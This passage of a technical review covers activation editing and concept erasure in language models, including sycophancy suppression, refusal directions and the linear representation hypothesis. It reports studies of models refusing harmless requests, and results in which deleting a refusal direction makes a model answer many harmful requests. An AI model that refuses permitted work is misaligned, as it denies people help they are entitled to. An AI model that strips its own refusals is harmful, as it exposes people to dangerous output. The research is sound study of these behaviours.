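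Several of their results fit this view. Four commercial models adopted false claims from sources other than the user, more often when the source seemed more reliable. When the user and a seemingly reliable source backed different wrong answers, the models followed the source more often than the user. They also followed the user's false claims about equally often whether the prompt said that the user or only a private grader would see the answer, so approval-seeking explains little of the effect.

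Models that resisted users' suggestions more also resisted good sources more. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21 per cent of the time and a trustworthy source's suggestion 27 per cent of the time, while the figures for Claude Sonnet 5 were 78 and 98 per cent. Instructions and steering meant to reduce sycophancy lowered both rates, with correlations of about 0.9 between the two drops. Shapira and colleagues also removed a small set of weights that supported sycophancy in open models. This left general abilities largely intact but made the models less likely to update their answers, including when reliable sources corrected them. The researchers had not used updating to choose the weights, so this result is better evidence of a shared mechanism than the overlap between the lists of components.

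In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) reached a more optimistic conclusion about a related pair of behaviours, agreeing with false claims and agreeing with true ones. They used simple arithmetic and facts that the model knew, and varied whether the user's claim was correct. In Qwen3 30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement had a cosine similarity of about 0.99 in early layers but 0.07 by layer 25. Steering along the direction for false agreement changed false agreement by an average of 16.6 points across layers, while the largest change in another behaviour averaged 1.0.

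However, the main experiment by Vennemeyer and colleagues could hardly have shown interference between agreement with true claims and agreement with false ones. Before steering, the model already agreed with nearly all the true claims and almost none of the false ones. They then tried to increase false agreement and reduce true agreement. A single direction for agreement in general could have produced similar results, because increasing it could hardly raise true agreement further and reducing it could hardly lower false agreement further. In a harder test on TruthfulQA, the model agreed with misinformation in about half of its answers before steering, which left more room for change. In that test, the target behaviour changed 4.5 times as much as any other when they steered false agreement, and 2.9 times as much when they steered true agreement. Steering was still somewhat selective, but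 less than the main experiment suggested.

Separating true from false agreement is also easier than separating updating on evidence from yielding to pressure. The model could already answer the questions correctly, so it could compare each claim with its own answer. This comparison would not help a model that starts with a wrong answer, because the evidence it should accept contradicts that answer.

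Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, tested suppression in Llama 3 8B. The model often agreed with whichever of two opposite opinions the user expressed, such as that cats are better than dogs or the reverse. Buchan added a difference-of-means direction pointing from agreement to disagreement. This reduced sycophantic agreement by 89 per cent and agreement with well-established facts by 14 per cent, although both had started above 90 per cent.

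The edit was fairly selective, even though the steering direction extended about equally far into the different subspaces occupied by sycophantic and factual agreement. Buchan suggests that the difference arises later, as the model generates its reply, or in individual attention heads whose signals mix in the residual stream. The selectivity also depended on the prompt. When a neutral instruction replaced the one to reply as a friend having a casual chat, a weaker version of the edit reduced agreement with correct statements from 100 to 70 per cent.

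### False and warranted refusals

In *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) tried to reduce false refusals, such as declining to explain how to kill the lights in a room, without weakening justified refusals. Of the works Goyal and Daumé reviewed, only this one fully checked a closely related behaviour.

Wang and colleagues found that the directions for false and warranted refusals overlap. They protected the shared component by removing it from the false-refusal direction before deleting that direction from the activations. Their aim resembles keeping factual information about gender while removing gender stereotypes. The table shows the share of requests that Llama 2 7B answered.

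| Edit | Harmful requests | Harmless requests (OR-Bench) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3% | 14.8% |
| False-refusal direction deleted | 46.1% | 100% |
| Same, with the shared component protected | 3.1% | 65.6% |

The protection preserved nearly all the warranted refusals, but the model still refused about a third of the harmless requests, such as one asking how to cut the heads off fish for cooking. Some of these false refusals probably depend on the shared component, so an edit that protects it cannot remove them. Relaxing the protection made the model answer more harmful requests as well as more harmless ones.

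Wang and colleagues tested the protected edit on five models. JailbreakBench is a set of harmful requests that they did not use to find the directions. The figures are the percentages of requests answered before and after the edit.

| Model | JailbreakBench (harmful) | OR-Bench (harmless) | XSTest (harmless) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 5 → 5 | 60.9 → 74.2 | 56.1 → 57.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4 → 6 | 27.3 → 47.6 | 86.4 → 93.9 |
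| Llama 2 7B | 3 → 5 | 14.8 → 65.6 | 13.6 → 42.4 |
| Llama 2 13B | 2 → 4 | 5.5 → 26.7 | 24.3 → 34.8 |
| Llama 2 70B | 5 → 5 | 4.7 → 30.5 | 40.9 → 51.5 |

General ability changed by about one point at most. This is among the clearest examples of selective suppression, since the unwanted behaviour became less common in all five models and the related one barely changed. The gains were largest on OR-Bench, which was also the source of the examples for the false-refusal direction.

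Small losses of protection are also easy to miss. In the first table, a reply counts as an answer unless it begins with a phrase such as "I cannot". When a trained classifier judged the replies, the number of harmful requests that Llama 2 7B answered rose from two to seven out of 128 (1.6 to 5.4 per cent). Goyal and Daumé later tested this method and four others, and found that models largely kept refusing ordinary harmful requests but became less resistant to adversarial prompts.

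Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, suggest that the direction of false refusals varies with the task. They studied Llama 3.1 8B on harmless tasks, such as translating a sentence or judging its sentiment, where the sentence itself sounded dangerous. At layer 17, the false-refusal directions had an average cosine similarity of only 0.41 with the direction of warranted refusals.

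An edit based on one general refusal direction reduced false refusals from 55 to 25 per cent but warranted ones from 65 to 20, so it did more harm than good. An edit adapted to each task was more precise, eliminating the false refusals, but it was still not selective because it cut warranted ones from 65 to 30 per cent. The analysis rests on only 48 false refusals, all from translation and sentiment tasks.

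Different directions can also have the same effect. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of unclear requests and of tasks the model cannot do. Most pairs had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and some were nearly perpendicular. Adding almost any of the directions still made the model refuse harmful and harmless requests alike. The directions differed mainly in how the resulting refusals were worded, from moral objections to expressions of confusion.

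Many of these edits were strong enough to make the model refuse nearly everything, which could hide differences between directions. But Joad and colleagues found a similar trade-off at lower strengths. Using sparse autoencoders, they also found that all 11 kinds of refusal share a core set of features, while other features are specific to one or a few kinds. Different directions can therefore activate the same core features.

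### Directions, components or examples?

Overlapping directions explain much of the damage in the experiment by Wang and colleagues, because removing the overlap restored nearly all the warranted refusals. But overlap predicts effects poorly in other studies. Joad and colleagues found that quite different directions had similar effects, and Buchan's direction extended equally into two subspaces but affected one behaviour far more than the other. As with more general side effects, an activation's geometry at one layer doesn't show how later layers will use it.

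Shared components may explain why both pairs are hard to separate. Evidence from removing weights suggests that yielding and updating depend on some of the same components, and the common core of refusal features suggests the same for refusals. Sharing components does not make separation impossible, because a component can respond differently to different inputs. Unlike deletion, which removes everything a component does, training can change when the component acts. After training on both behaviours, Llama 3.1 yielded less and updated more on three of the four datasets.

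The choice of examples may be a larger obstacle to separating yielding from updating. Ma and colleagues' yielding examples begin with a correct answer, followed by an unsupported push towards a wrong one. Their updating examples begin with a wrong answer, followed by evidence for the correct one. The two groups therefore differ in the initial answer, the presence of evidence and the truth of the suggestion, so comparing them cannot show which of these differences a direction has captured.

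A better set of examples would vary these factors separately. It would include cases where a user pushes for the correct answer without giving a reason, and cases where credible evidence supports a wrong answer. Shapira and colleagues included both kinds, but used them to measure behaviour rather than to find directions that separate supported from unsupported claims.

Refusal experiments have a similar weakness, since harmful and harmless requests often come from different datasets. Maskey and colleagues trained a classifier that could tell the two kinds of refusal apart almost perfectly from the first layer, but they warn that it may only have recognised the wording. Pairs of harmful and harmless requests that use the same alarming words would give an editing method a better chance of finding the difference in purpose.

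## Is a suppressed concept gone or only hidden?

An edit can stop a model from showing a concept and still leave the information in its activations. Reports of successful suppression or erasure may mean any of four things:

- The model's output no longer shows the concept.
- A linear probe cannot read the concept from the edited activations.
- A non-linear probe cannot read it either.
- Later layers cannot rebuild it.

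If no non-linear probe can recover a concept, no linear probe can either, since linear probes are a special case. Most other inferences from one test of suppression to another fail. A model may stop showing a concept in its output but still represent it. It may also keep showing a concept that no linear probe can find, because its later layers are not linear. Even perfect erasure at one token may not be enough, since attention can bring the concept back from a token that the edit missed.

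### A network small enough to trace

Samanta and colleagues studied the difference between hiding a concept and deleting it in a toy network with 16 input features. Each feature has a one-in-ten chance of being present, with a strength between 0.2 and 1. An encoder compresses the 16 input values into a hidden layer of four numbers, from which a decoder estimates all 16. The researchers gave features A and B opposite directions in the hidden layer, so the layer records only the difference between their strengths. For example, A alone at 0.3 produces the same hidden values as A at 0.6 with B at 0.3.

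AUROC here measures how well the network's B output detects B. It is the probability that a random input containing B gets a higher score than a random input without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. The table shows averages over 30 networks.

| Edit | Detection of B (AUROC) | Error on A |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.853 | 0.0203 |
| B's direction deleted from the hidden layer | 0.499 | 0.0457 |
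| LEACE | 0.502 | 0.0440 |
| B's output trained towards zero, encoder fixed | 0.504 | 0.0203 |

LEACE made B undetectable but more than doubled the error on A, which is unavoidable when both features lie on one axis. Training B's output towards zero could not affect A, because the encoder was frozen and each output has its own weights.

The output edit also left all the information about B in the hidden layer. Each output is a weighted sum plus a constant bias, and the network replaces negative results with zero. Suppose B's score is the strength of B minus the strength of A, plus a bias that training has pushed down to −1.2. An input with only B at 0.5 scores −0.7, and one with only A at 0.5 scores −1.7. Both become zero, so the network appears to have lost B. If someone raises the bias to −0.1, the scores become 0.4 and −0.6. Only the second is replaced with zero, so the output distinguishes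 the two inputs again.

Restoring B's original bias did this in the real networks. In a separate set of 100, detection rose from 0.505 to 0.815. The recovery was partial. At a threshold that wrongly flagged about 1 per cent of inputs without B, the restored output correctly flagged 35.5 per cent of inputs with B.

A larger output does not always mean a concept has come back. Samanta and colleagues also tried using the score's absolute value, which turns −0.7 into 0.7 and −1.7 into 1.7. This increased B's output, but it did so more for inputs that contained only A, and detection fell to 0.159, far worse than guessing. A test of recovery therefore needs inputs both with and without the concept.

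Information can also remain when the output is tiny. When the researchers used a smooth output function that does not cut scores off at zero, suppression shrank B's typical output from 0.136 to 0.007, but detection stayed at 0.851.

### Training the encoder as well

B became much harder to recover when suppression also changed the encoder. With the encoder and decoder learning at the same rate, the length of B's vector in the hidden layer fell from 0.2 to 0.0023. Restoring the bias no longer helped recover B, and a linear probe's score on the hidden layer fell from 0.867 to 0.511. A non-linear probe built from decision trees still scored 0.722, down from 0.931 before suppression, so some trace of B remained even though the other results would normally count as deletion. The trace was fragile, since adding noise a tenth as large as the hidden layer's typical values reduced the tree probe's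 score to 0.502.

Training the other outputs was enough to cause most of the shrinkage. After suppressing B, Samanta and colleagues trained only the networks' other 15 outputs, and B's vector still shrank to 0.0025. B is unrelated to the other features, so its presence in the hidden layer only interferes with their reconstruction, and training reduces that interference. When the researchers set B to zero in every training input, it caused no interference and its vector kept its full length. This mechanism may matter for methods that retrain a model to forget. It cannot help activation editing, which leaves the weights unchanged.

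The toy network has known, independent features and almost no depth, whereas concepts in language are correlated and pass through dozens of layers. The researchers also imposed the opposite directions. When they let networks learn their own encoders, restoring the bias raised detection from 0.540 to only 0.658, compared with 0.795 before suppression. With an additional trainable layer, restoring the bias raised detection only from 0.509 to 0.538. The repair also requires a saved copy of the old bias. The experiment shows that a suppressed concept can survive, but not how often this happens in language models.

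### Why linear erasure leaves traces

Linearly guarded classes have the same average activation but can still differ in spread or shape, and a non-linear probe can use those differences.

Suppose a concept is coded by distance from the origin. One class has the activations (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the other has the same four points multiplied by three. Both classes average zero, so the concept is already linearly guarded and LEACE would change nothing. But the rule "more than 2 from the origin" classifies every example correctly. The next layer could separate the classes with four neurons that each take one coordinate or its negative as input and replace negative values with zero. Their outputs sum to 1 for the first class and 3 for the second. A transformer's normalisation step would remove this difference if these were the only two coordinates, but would barely affect it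 if they were two among thousands.

An obvious remedy is to add functions of the coordinates, such as their squares, and erase the concept linearly in the larger space. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) object in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* that this protects only against probes that are linear in that space. For instance, a coordinate might be −1 or 1 equally often in one class. In the other, it might be 0 three quarters of the time and otherwise −2 or 2 with equal probability. The values average 0 and their squares average 1 in both classes, so an eraser that used both would remove nothing, but a nonlinear probe could still tell the classes apart because they never share a value.

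### Matching whole distributions

LEOPARD, the method that Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, introduced, looks for an orthogonal projection after which the classes have the same distribution. It measures the mismatch between two classes as

average similarity within class 1 + average similarity within class 2 − 2 × average similarity between the classes

The similarity of two points is close to 1 if they are near each other and falls towards 0 as they move apart. With this similarity measure, the mismatch is zero only if the distributions are identical. The editor sets how many dimensions to keep, and training finds the projection with that many dimensions that has the smallest mismatch. The version in the table first deletes the linear signal with an orthogonal form of LEACE. All figures are percentages. "Race" means whether a tweet is in African-American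 or Standard American English.

| Concept removed | Dimensions kept | Probe accuracy, before → after | Guessing | Other information, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, Bias in Bios | 150 | 99.4 → 55.9 | 53.5 | Profession: 80.0 → 65.5 |
| Gender, Bias in Bios | 50 | 99.4 → 54.1 | 53.5 | Profession: 80.0 → 54.1 |
| Race, tweets | 15 | 88.0 → 57.2 | 50.0 | Sentiment: 75.8 → 70.2 |

Removing the last 1.8 points of gender information lowered accuracy on profession by another 11.4 points. Linear erasure reduces accuracy much less. LEACE lowered it by only two points in the earlier experiment on similar data.

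LEOPARD removes a lot of other information, partly because an orthogonal projection can only delete dimensions. In the distance example, projecting the points onto any single line leaves one class spread three times as widely as the other. To remove that difference, LEOPARD would have to delete both coordinates, along with any other information they contain.

Obliviator, Akbari and colleagues' method, can rearrange activations as well as delete dimensions. It trains a small network to produce edited activations with less statistical dependence on the unwanted concept, while preserving their dependence on the original activations and, if labels are available, on the task. It then selects functions of the edited activations that carry wanted information and are uncorrelated with the unwanted concept, and repeats both steps. In six comparisons, the best earlier eraser left the concept predictable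 at 8 to 14 points above chance, while Obliviator reduced prediction to chance or close to it.

Erasing gender from BERT's activations without using profession labels took about eight minutes. Two thirds of that time was spent removing the last traces, which lowered the probe's accuracy from 60 per cent to chance.

The amount of other information Obliviator destroyed depended on the data. In one experiment, Akbari and colleagues varied the share of happy tweets written in African-American English and gave the sad tweets the opposite mix. The table shows accuracy at predicting sentiment before the edit and after the edit had cut accuracy at predicting race to 55 per cent.

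| Happy tweets in African-American English | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.4% | 74.5% |
| 60% | 75.6% | 69.6% |
| 70% | 74.2% | 62.8% |
| 80% | 72.4% | 57.8% |

The edit lowered the sentiment score by less than one point with balanced data, but by almost 15 with the most skewed data, which left sentiment barely readable. Akbari and colleagues attribute the loss to skewed samples giving a biased estimate of the dependence. A simpler obstacle is that a tweet's sentiment correctly predicts its dialect four times out of five in the most skewed set, so no eraser can remove all evidence of dialect and keep sentiment fully readable.

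The trade-off also depends on the model. Obliviator lost less information about profession with a newer seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek model than with BERT, and only a little when it had profession labels to guide it. Akbari and colleagues take this to suggest that the trade-off comes from how a particular model represents the two concepts, and not necessarily from a link between them in the world.

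Neither team has yet shown that its method can suppress a concept in a running language model, because both tested classifiers trained on the edited vectors instead. Avitan and colleagues note that Obliviator's output can have a different number of dimensions from the original activation, in which case it can't be put back into the model as it is.

### One failed probe is weak evidence

Akbari and colleagues also found that two kinds of non-linear probe can give very different results. After a simpler eraser had edited the activations, small neural networks predicted the concept no better than chance, while a support vector machine reached about 80 per cent accuracy. When the researchers reduced the number of dimensions, the neural networks did about as well as the support vector machine. The eraser had therefore left the information in the activations, but in a form that made the neural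 networks hard to train.

Akbari and colleagues reported the highest accuracy from ten probes, which may explain why older methods look worse in their tests. Saillenfest and Lemberger used ordinary neural networks as probes and measured 56.4 per cent accuracy for gender after applying an earlier eraser called KRaM, within three points of chance. Akbari and colleagues found that accuracy stayed at least eight points above chance after every earlier method they tried on similar data, including KRaM. They did not test LEOPARD, so its 55.9 per cent could also rise with stronger probes.

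### How later layers compensate

When researchers delete one component of a model, the output often changes less than expected because later components compensate, which is called self-repair. In 2023 McGrath and colleagues observed it across the layers of Chinchilla 7B and named it the Hydra effect. A later study by Rushing and Nanda described it as noisy and unlikely to have a single cause.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, propose that much of the apparent repair is opposition that was already there. They asked four models whether factual statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the answer. The researchers varied the signal λ in these neurons from 1 (normal) through 0 (the same for true and false statements) to −1 (swapped), and measured how much each of 81 later directions supported the right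 answer. For 68 of them, the support followed a straight line:

support = own + γλ

Of these, 52 had a negative γ, so they worked against the signal in the normal model. Suppose the main neurons contribute 10 to the right answer, and a later direction has own = 1 and γ = −3. Normally the later direction contributes −2, for a total of 8. With λ at 0, the main neurons contribute nothing and the later direction contributes 1. The total falls by only 7 when the main neurons' contribution falls by 10. This looks like a repair, although the same rule determines the later direction's contribution in both cases.

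The remaining 1 matters for erasure because at λ = 0 the edited neurons no longer distinguish true statements from false ones, so any support for the right answer must come through another route. This compensation makes an edit look weaker than it is, but it does not recreate deleted information. The concept stays available through routes that the edit missed.

The same analysis shows a risk in orthogonal deletion. Suppose activations measure 5 along a truth direction for true statements and 3 for false ones. Deleting the direction sets both to 0, which is further from 5 than any ordinary false statement, so later layers may process every statement as if it were emphatically false. LEACE instead subtracts only the deviation from the mean, which sets both measurements to the average, 4, a neutral value.

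Ahmad and colleagues tested one task at one token. Seven of the ten heads they could test in a well-studied GPT-2 circuit also fitted their rule. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports a more mixed picture in Pythia-410M. As the researchers removed ten attention heads one at a time, heads that normally suppress copying stopped doing so, which fits the idea of released opposition. Backup heads also contributed more, but not when the researchers removed only the direct input from the deleted heads, so the backup heads' response seems to depend on indirect paths through the network.

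Adjacent layers can also undo an edit. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to write a vector that partly opposes the previous layer's vector, with an average cosine of about −0.2. When the researchers doubled a layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed the contribution, the next layer often wrote in the removed direction instead, particularly early in the network.

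When a small change is made along certain directions, the next layer responds by adding roughly that change multiplied by a constant. In the layers with this pattern, the constants for the strongest directions clustered around −1 and 0.5. If an edit removes 2 units along a direction with a constant of −1, the next layer adds 2 more than it otherwise would, which cancels the edit. With a constant of 0.5, the next layer removes 1 more unit, for a total loss of 3. An edit at a single layer may vanish or grow, depending on the direction. Patrawala and colleagues suggest steering along directions where the next layer does not respond, but they have not tested this.

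Deleting a direction after every layer prevents later layers from restoring it, but disrupts the model more. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) studied 54 artificial impairments of language models and found a direction for each. Removing that direction after every layer of the unimpaired model changed its answer in all 54 cases, and 20 of the answers failed a fluency check. After repeated deletion, the model can still represent the concept along other directions. Fitting a new eraser at each layer, as Belrose and colleagues did, reduces this risk but guarantees only linear erasure.

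### Different uses need different guarantees

An editor who wants a chatbot to make fewer stereotyped assumptions only needs to change its output on the prompts it will receive. Traces of the concept in the activations do no harm if the model does not act on them, and removing them may damage abilities the editor wants to keep. In the toy network, only the edit that hid B at the output spared A. If users will try to bring the behaviour back, the editor also needs to test hostile prompts, because users may be able to recover a hidden concept.

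Linear guardedness is enough for an organisation that passes edited vectors to a linear classifier it controls and only wants to stop that classifier from predicting gender across the whole dataset. It does not guarantee fair decisions, as the refitted classifier in the LEACE experiment showed. Fair decisions may also not require complete erasure. A mild version of LEOPARD that kept 250 dimensions cut the typical gender gap in accuracy from 0.156 to 0.106, while accuracy on profession fell from 79.5 to 70.1 per cent.

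Protecting private information is much harder. A recipient of the edited vectors can train any probe, add outside data and try again later with better methods. Protection would require the vectors to be statistically independent of the private attribute, and failed probes can support that claim but cannot prove it. If the recipient also has the model's weights and the original text, the edit offers no protection, because they can run the model without it.

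Researchers who delete a concept to test whether a model uses it need to know that later layers cannot rebuild it. Otherwise, an unchanged answer could mean that the model does not need the concept or that it got the concept another way. They also need to rule out general damage to the model, which was a problem in the part-of-speech experiments.

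## What does selective editing show about the linear representation hypothesis?

The success of linear edits supports a modest version of the linear representation hypothesis, in which many concepts vary along directions that editing methods can find and use. It gives much less support to a stronger version, in which these methods can change each concept without affecting the others. Few studies are designed to test either version. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of earlier work uses the hypothesis mainly as an assumption, to justify tools such as probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders.

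### Three meanings of "linear"

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, distinguish three claims that share the name:

- Subspace: pairs of words that differ only in the concept all differ along the same direction. "Queen" minus "king" points the same way as "woman" minus "man".
- Measurement: a linear probe can read the concept from the activation.
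- Intervention: adding a vector changes the concept and leaves other concepts alone.

Only the intervention claim concerns selective editing. Park and colleagues prove that the three are connected at the end of the model, where a word's score is the dot product of the final activation λ with the word's vector γ. The log-odds of "queen" over "king" are then

λ · (γ(queen) − γ(king))

If all such differences point along one direction γ_W, the log-odds for each male-female pair are a multiple of λ·γ_W. A linear probe with weights γ_W can therefore measure the concept, so the subspace claim implies the measurement claim.

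The direction for reading a concept is usually not the direction for changing it. Adding a vector s to the activation changes the reading for gender by s·γ_W and the reading for another concept, Z, by s·γ_Z. For a selective edit, s·γ_W must be positive and s·γ_Z must be zero for every concept Z that should stay the same. Using the reading direction γ_W as s usually doesn't meet the second condition.

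### An inner product that makes separate concepts perpendicular

Two concepts are causally separable if every combination of their values is possible. Gender and language are separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist. Changing English to French and changing English to Russian are not separable, because the same word cannot undergo both changes.

Suppose the reading direction for gender is u = (1, 0) and the one for language is v = (1, 1). They meet at 45 degrees, so adding u to an activation changes both concepts. Now replace the dot product with another inner product, meaning another rule for multiplying vectors that defines lengths and angles:

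⟨x, y⟩ = (x₁ − x₂)(y₁ − y₂) + x₂y₂

Under this rule, ⟨u, v⟩ = (1)(0) + (0)(1) = 0, so the two directions are perpendicular. The rule amounts to using x₁ − x₂ and x₂ as coordinates, which turns u into (1, 0) and v into (0, 1). The rule's matrix has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2). Multiplying a reading direction by this matrix gives the direction for changing that concept alone.

| Vector added to the activation | Change in gender reading | Change in language reading |
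|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), for reading gender | 1 | 1 |
| (1, −1), for changing gender | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1), for changing language | 0 | 1 |

A causal inner product makes the directions of every pair of causally separable concepts perpendicular. Finding an inner product that does this for a few chosen concepts is not evidence of this general property, because one exists for any set of linearly independent directions, including any two that aren't parallel. A test therefore has to derive the inner product from something other than the concepts it is testing.

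Park and colleagues estimate the causal inner product from the covariance of the vocabulary's word vectors. They reason that separable concepts should be uncorrelated across the vocabulary, since knowing that a randomly chosen word is French doesn't help much in predicting whether it refers to a man or a woman. Using the inverse of the covariance matrix to define the inner product then makes the concepts' directions perpendicular. This is equivalent to the whitening step of LEACE, applied to word vectors instead of activations.

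Training fixes only the dot products between activations and word vectors, so ordinary angles have no special status. For example, doubling the first coordinate of every word vector and halving it in every final activation changes the angles between word vectors but leaves all predictions the same. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* distinguishes versions of the hypothesis by which representations each version treats as the same. If two representations count as the same whenever an invertible linear map connects them, a cosine between concept directions means little without a specified inner product.

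### Testing the formal version

Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 7B, including gender, verb tense, capitalisation and pairs of languages. For every concept except the relation between a thing and its parts, the word pairs for that concept shared a direction much more than random pairs did. The directions for most pairs of concepts were nearly perpendicular under the estimated inner product. The exceptions were mainly related concepts, such as different verb forms.

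*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* disputes the second result and reports that this kind of perpendicularity appears practically everywhere, even where it should not. This is unsurprising because two random directions in LLaMA-2's 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in magnitude. Near-zero values are therefore weak evidence that the inner product reflects meaning. The same problem affects *When Language Representations Interact* (2026), which uses near-zero values to judge how separable concepts are across languages.

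The interventions are better evidence. Adding the computed gender vector raised the log-odds of "queen" over "king" but did not change the log-odds of "King" over "king", which differ only in capitalisation. After "Long live the", adding the vector at the highest strength made "queen" the most likely next word and pushed "king" out of the top five.

These tests measured one word at the last layer. Most activation editing happens in the middle layers, which Park and colleagues did not study, and affects whole replies. Their definition also requires the concept's value to be readable from the output word. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that truthfulness does not correspond to particular pairs of words, and that one pair may reflect several concepts. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts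 in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) extends the definition to concepts without a natural opposite, such as whether a word refers to an animal.

### What an editor should expect

If the hypothesis held exactly at the edited layer, an editor with the right inner product could use the same vectors to change or delete any separable concept without affecting the others. In the example, the activation (3, 2) has a gender reading of 3 and a language reading of 5. Subtracting 3 times (1, −1) gives (0, 5), which reduces the gender reading to 0 and leaves the language reading at 5. Orthogonal deletion gives (0, 2), which also reduces the gender reading to 0 but lowers the language reading to 2.

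The selective deletion is an oblique projection in ordinary coordinates, so the bound on stretching still applies. The deletion can lengthen an activation by a factor of up to 1.41. Changing the inner product helps an editor find the edit, but later layers still receive the stretched activation.

Two concepts can be correlated and still be separable. A plumber can be a woman even if most plumbers in the training text are men, so stereotypical and factual gender can vary separately. But a direction computed from natural text with a probe or a difference of means will pick up the correlation, and an edit along it may not be selective even if the linear representation hypothesis is true.

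The hypothesis does not guarantee that concepts can be edited separately if they are logically linked or produce the same output, even with perfect estimates of their directions. The five kinds of refusal that Sharma and colleagues tried to separate all produce the word "refuse", so under the formal definition they are one concept with respect to that word. The failure to separate them is therefore consistent with the hypothesis.

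### More concepts than dimensions

A model with 4,096 numbers per activation can hold at most 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, and language probably contains many more concepts than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, models cope by giving concepts directions that are only nearly perpendicular. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, state it as

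activation = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + f₃v₃ + …

where vᵢ is a concept's direction and fᵢ is its strength, which is zero for most concepts in any one text. The number of concepts is much larger than the number of dimensions, and no two directions have a dot product above a small limit.

The minimum interference depends on how many concepts there are relative to the number of dimensions. Three concepts in a plane can at best point 120 degrees apart, which gives cosines of −0.5, so raising one by 1 lowers the readings of the other two by 0.5. No inner product can make all three perpendicular. With thousands of dimensions, the overlaps can be tiny. At a typical cosine of 0.016, deleting one unit of a concept changes another's reading by 0.016. If 100 unrelated concepts are active at strength 1, their overlaps with one direction partly cancel, as random errors do, and add up to about 0.16.

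Crowding therefore makes some interference unavoidable, but it cannot by itself explain the cosines of 0.4 to 0.94 between directions in earlier experiments. Related meanings and shared features of the examples are more likely causes, and whoever edits the model can choose different examples.

A model might avoid overlap between concepts by representing each one in its own coordinate. Mueller and colleagues compared raw activation coordinates with sparse autoencoder features in Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B, and found that the autoencoder features separated the labelled concepts better. That result does not cover neurons inside an MLP, where individual coordinates have a special role because a non-linear function acts on each neuron separately.

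### How well do the predictions hold?

Several earlier results favour the hypothesis. Directions derived from contrasting examples change the intended behaviour far more than random directions of equal length, and some linear edits, such as those that reduce false refusals, do this with few side effects. The comparison with random directions is weak support, though, because a direction that mixes three concepts would also change the behaviour more than a random one.

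Aparin and Gaintseva found that probes can read concepts from an activation's angle but barely from its length, which also supports the idea that concepts are directions. However, their four datasets covered only truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity.

Their results also complicate the use of addition, because if angle carries the concept, adding the same vector has a different effect on tokens whose activations differ in length. Adding a vector of length 1 to a perpendicular activation of length 1 turns it by 45 degrees, but adding it to one of length 10 turns it by about 6 degrees. Aparin and Gaintseva therefore turned every activation to the same angle with the concept direction and varied only its length. At the largest angle change, making the activations 20 per cent longer than before the edit gave the lowest perplexity in every test, reducing it by a factor of up to 1.8 with little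 change in the steered behaviour.

In SEA's results on social bias, only a non-linear edit changed accuracy much. This does not show that bias lacks a linear direction, because linear SEA can miss a concept that shifts every activation by the same vector.

Asymmetric side effects are harder to interpret. Suppose two behaviours have their own perpendicular coordinates, a and b, at the edited layer, and later layers compute

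behaviour A = a
behaviour B = b + max(0, a)

Suppose a linear probe can perfectly read two concepts, a and b, which drive behaviours A and B respectively. Raising a from zero to 1 also raises B by 1, but lowering a below zero leaves B unchanged, and changing b never affects A. These asymmetric side effects are compatible with both concepts being linear at the edited layer. They also show that being able to read a concept linearly does not guarantee a selective edit at that layer, because the proof connecting the two applies only at the end of the model.

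### Concepts that need several directions

Engels and colleagues question the assumption that every concept has a single direction. A concept may occupy a plane only because it combines two simpler concepts. These might vary independently, as latitude and longitude could, or never occur together, as could be the case for dog breeds that each have their own direction. Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift of the coordinates splits it into parts of either kind.

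The main example is the days of the week, which lie in order around a circle. If the circle has radius 1, with Monday at 0 degrees and the other days at equal steps, deleting the vertical coordinate moves Tuesday and Sunday to the same point, 0.62 on the horizontal axis. Wednesday likewise coincides with Saturday, and Thursday with Friday. Deleting one direction therefore makes some days indistinguishable without removing the concept, while deleting the whole plane removes it.

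To test whether models use the weekday circle, Engels and colleagues asked them questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?" Llama 3 8B answered 29 of 49 correctly and Mistral 7B answered 31. They then moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as copying the whole activation from a question about the other day. GPT-2 also has a weekday circle but answered only eight questions correctly, so finding a circle does not show that a model can calculate with it.

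These circles contradict the claim that every concept has one direction, but not the broader claim that concepts occupy linear subspaces. Engels and colleagues make this distinction. They found few other clear examples and did not know whether such features are rare or their search missed them.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, steered Llama 3.1 8B around the circle of days in equal steps. When they edited layer 2, the output changed little near each day and rapidly between days. The effect of such an edit is not proportional to its size, so an editor might see almost no change until a slightly stronger edit switches the day.

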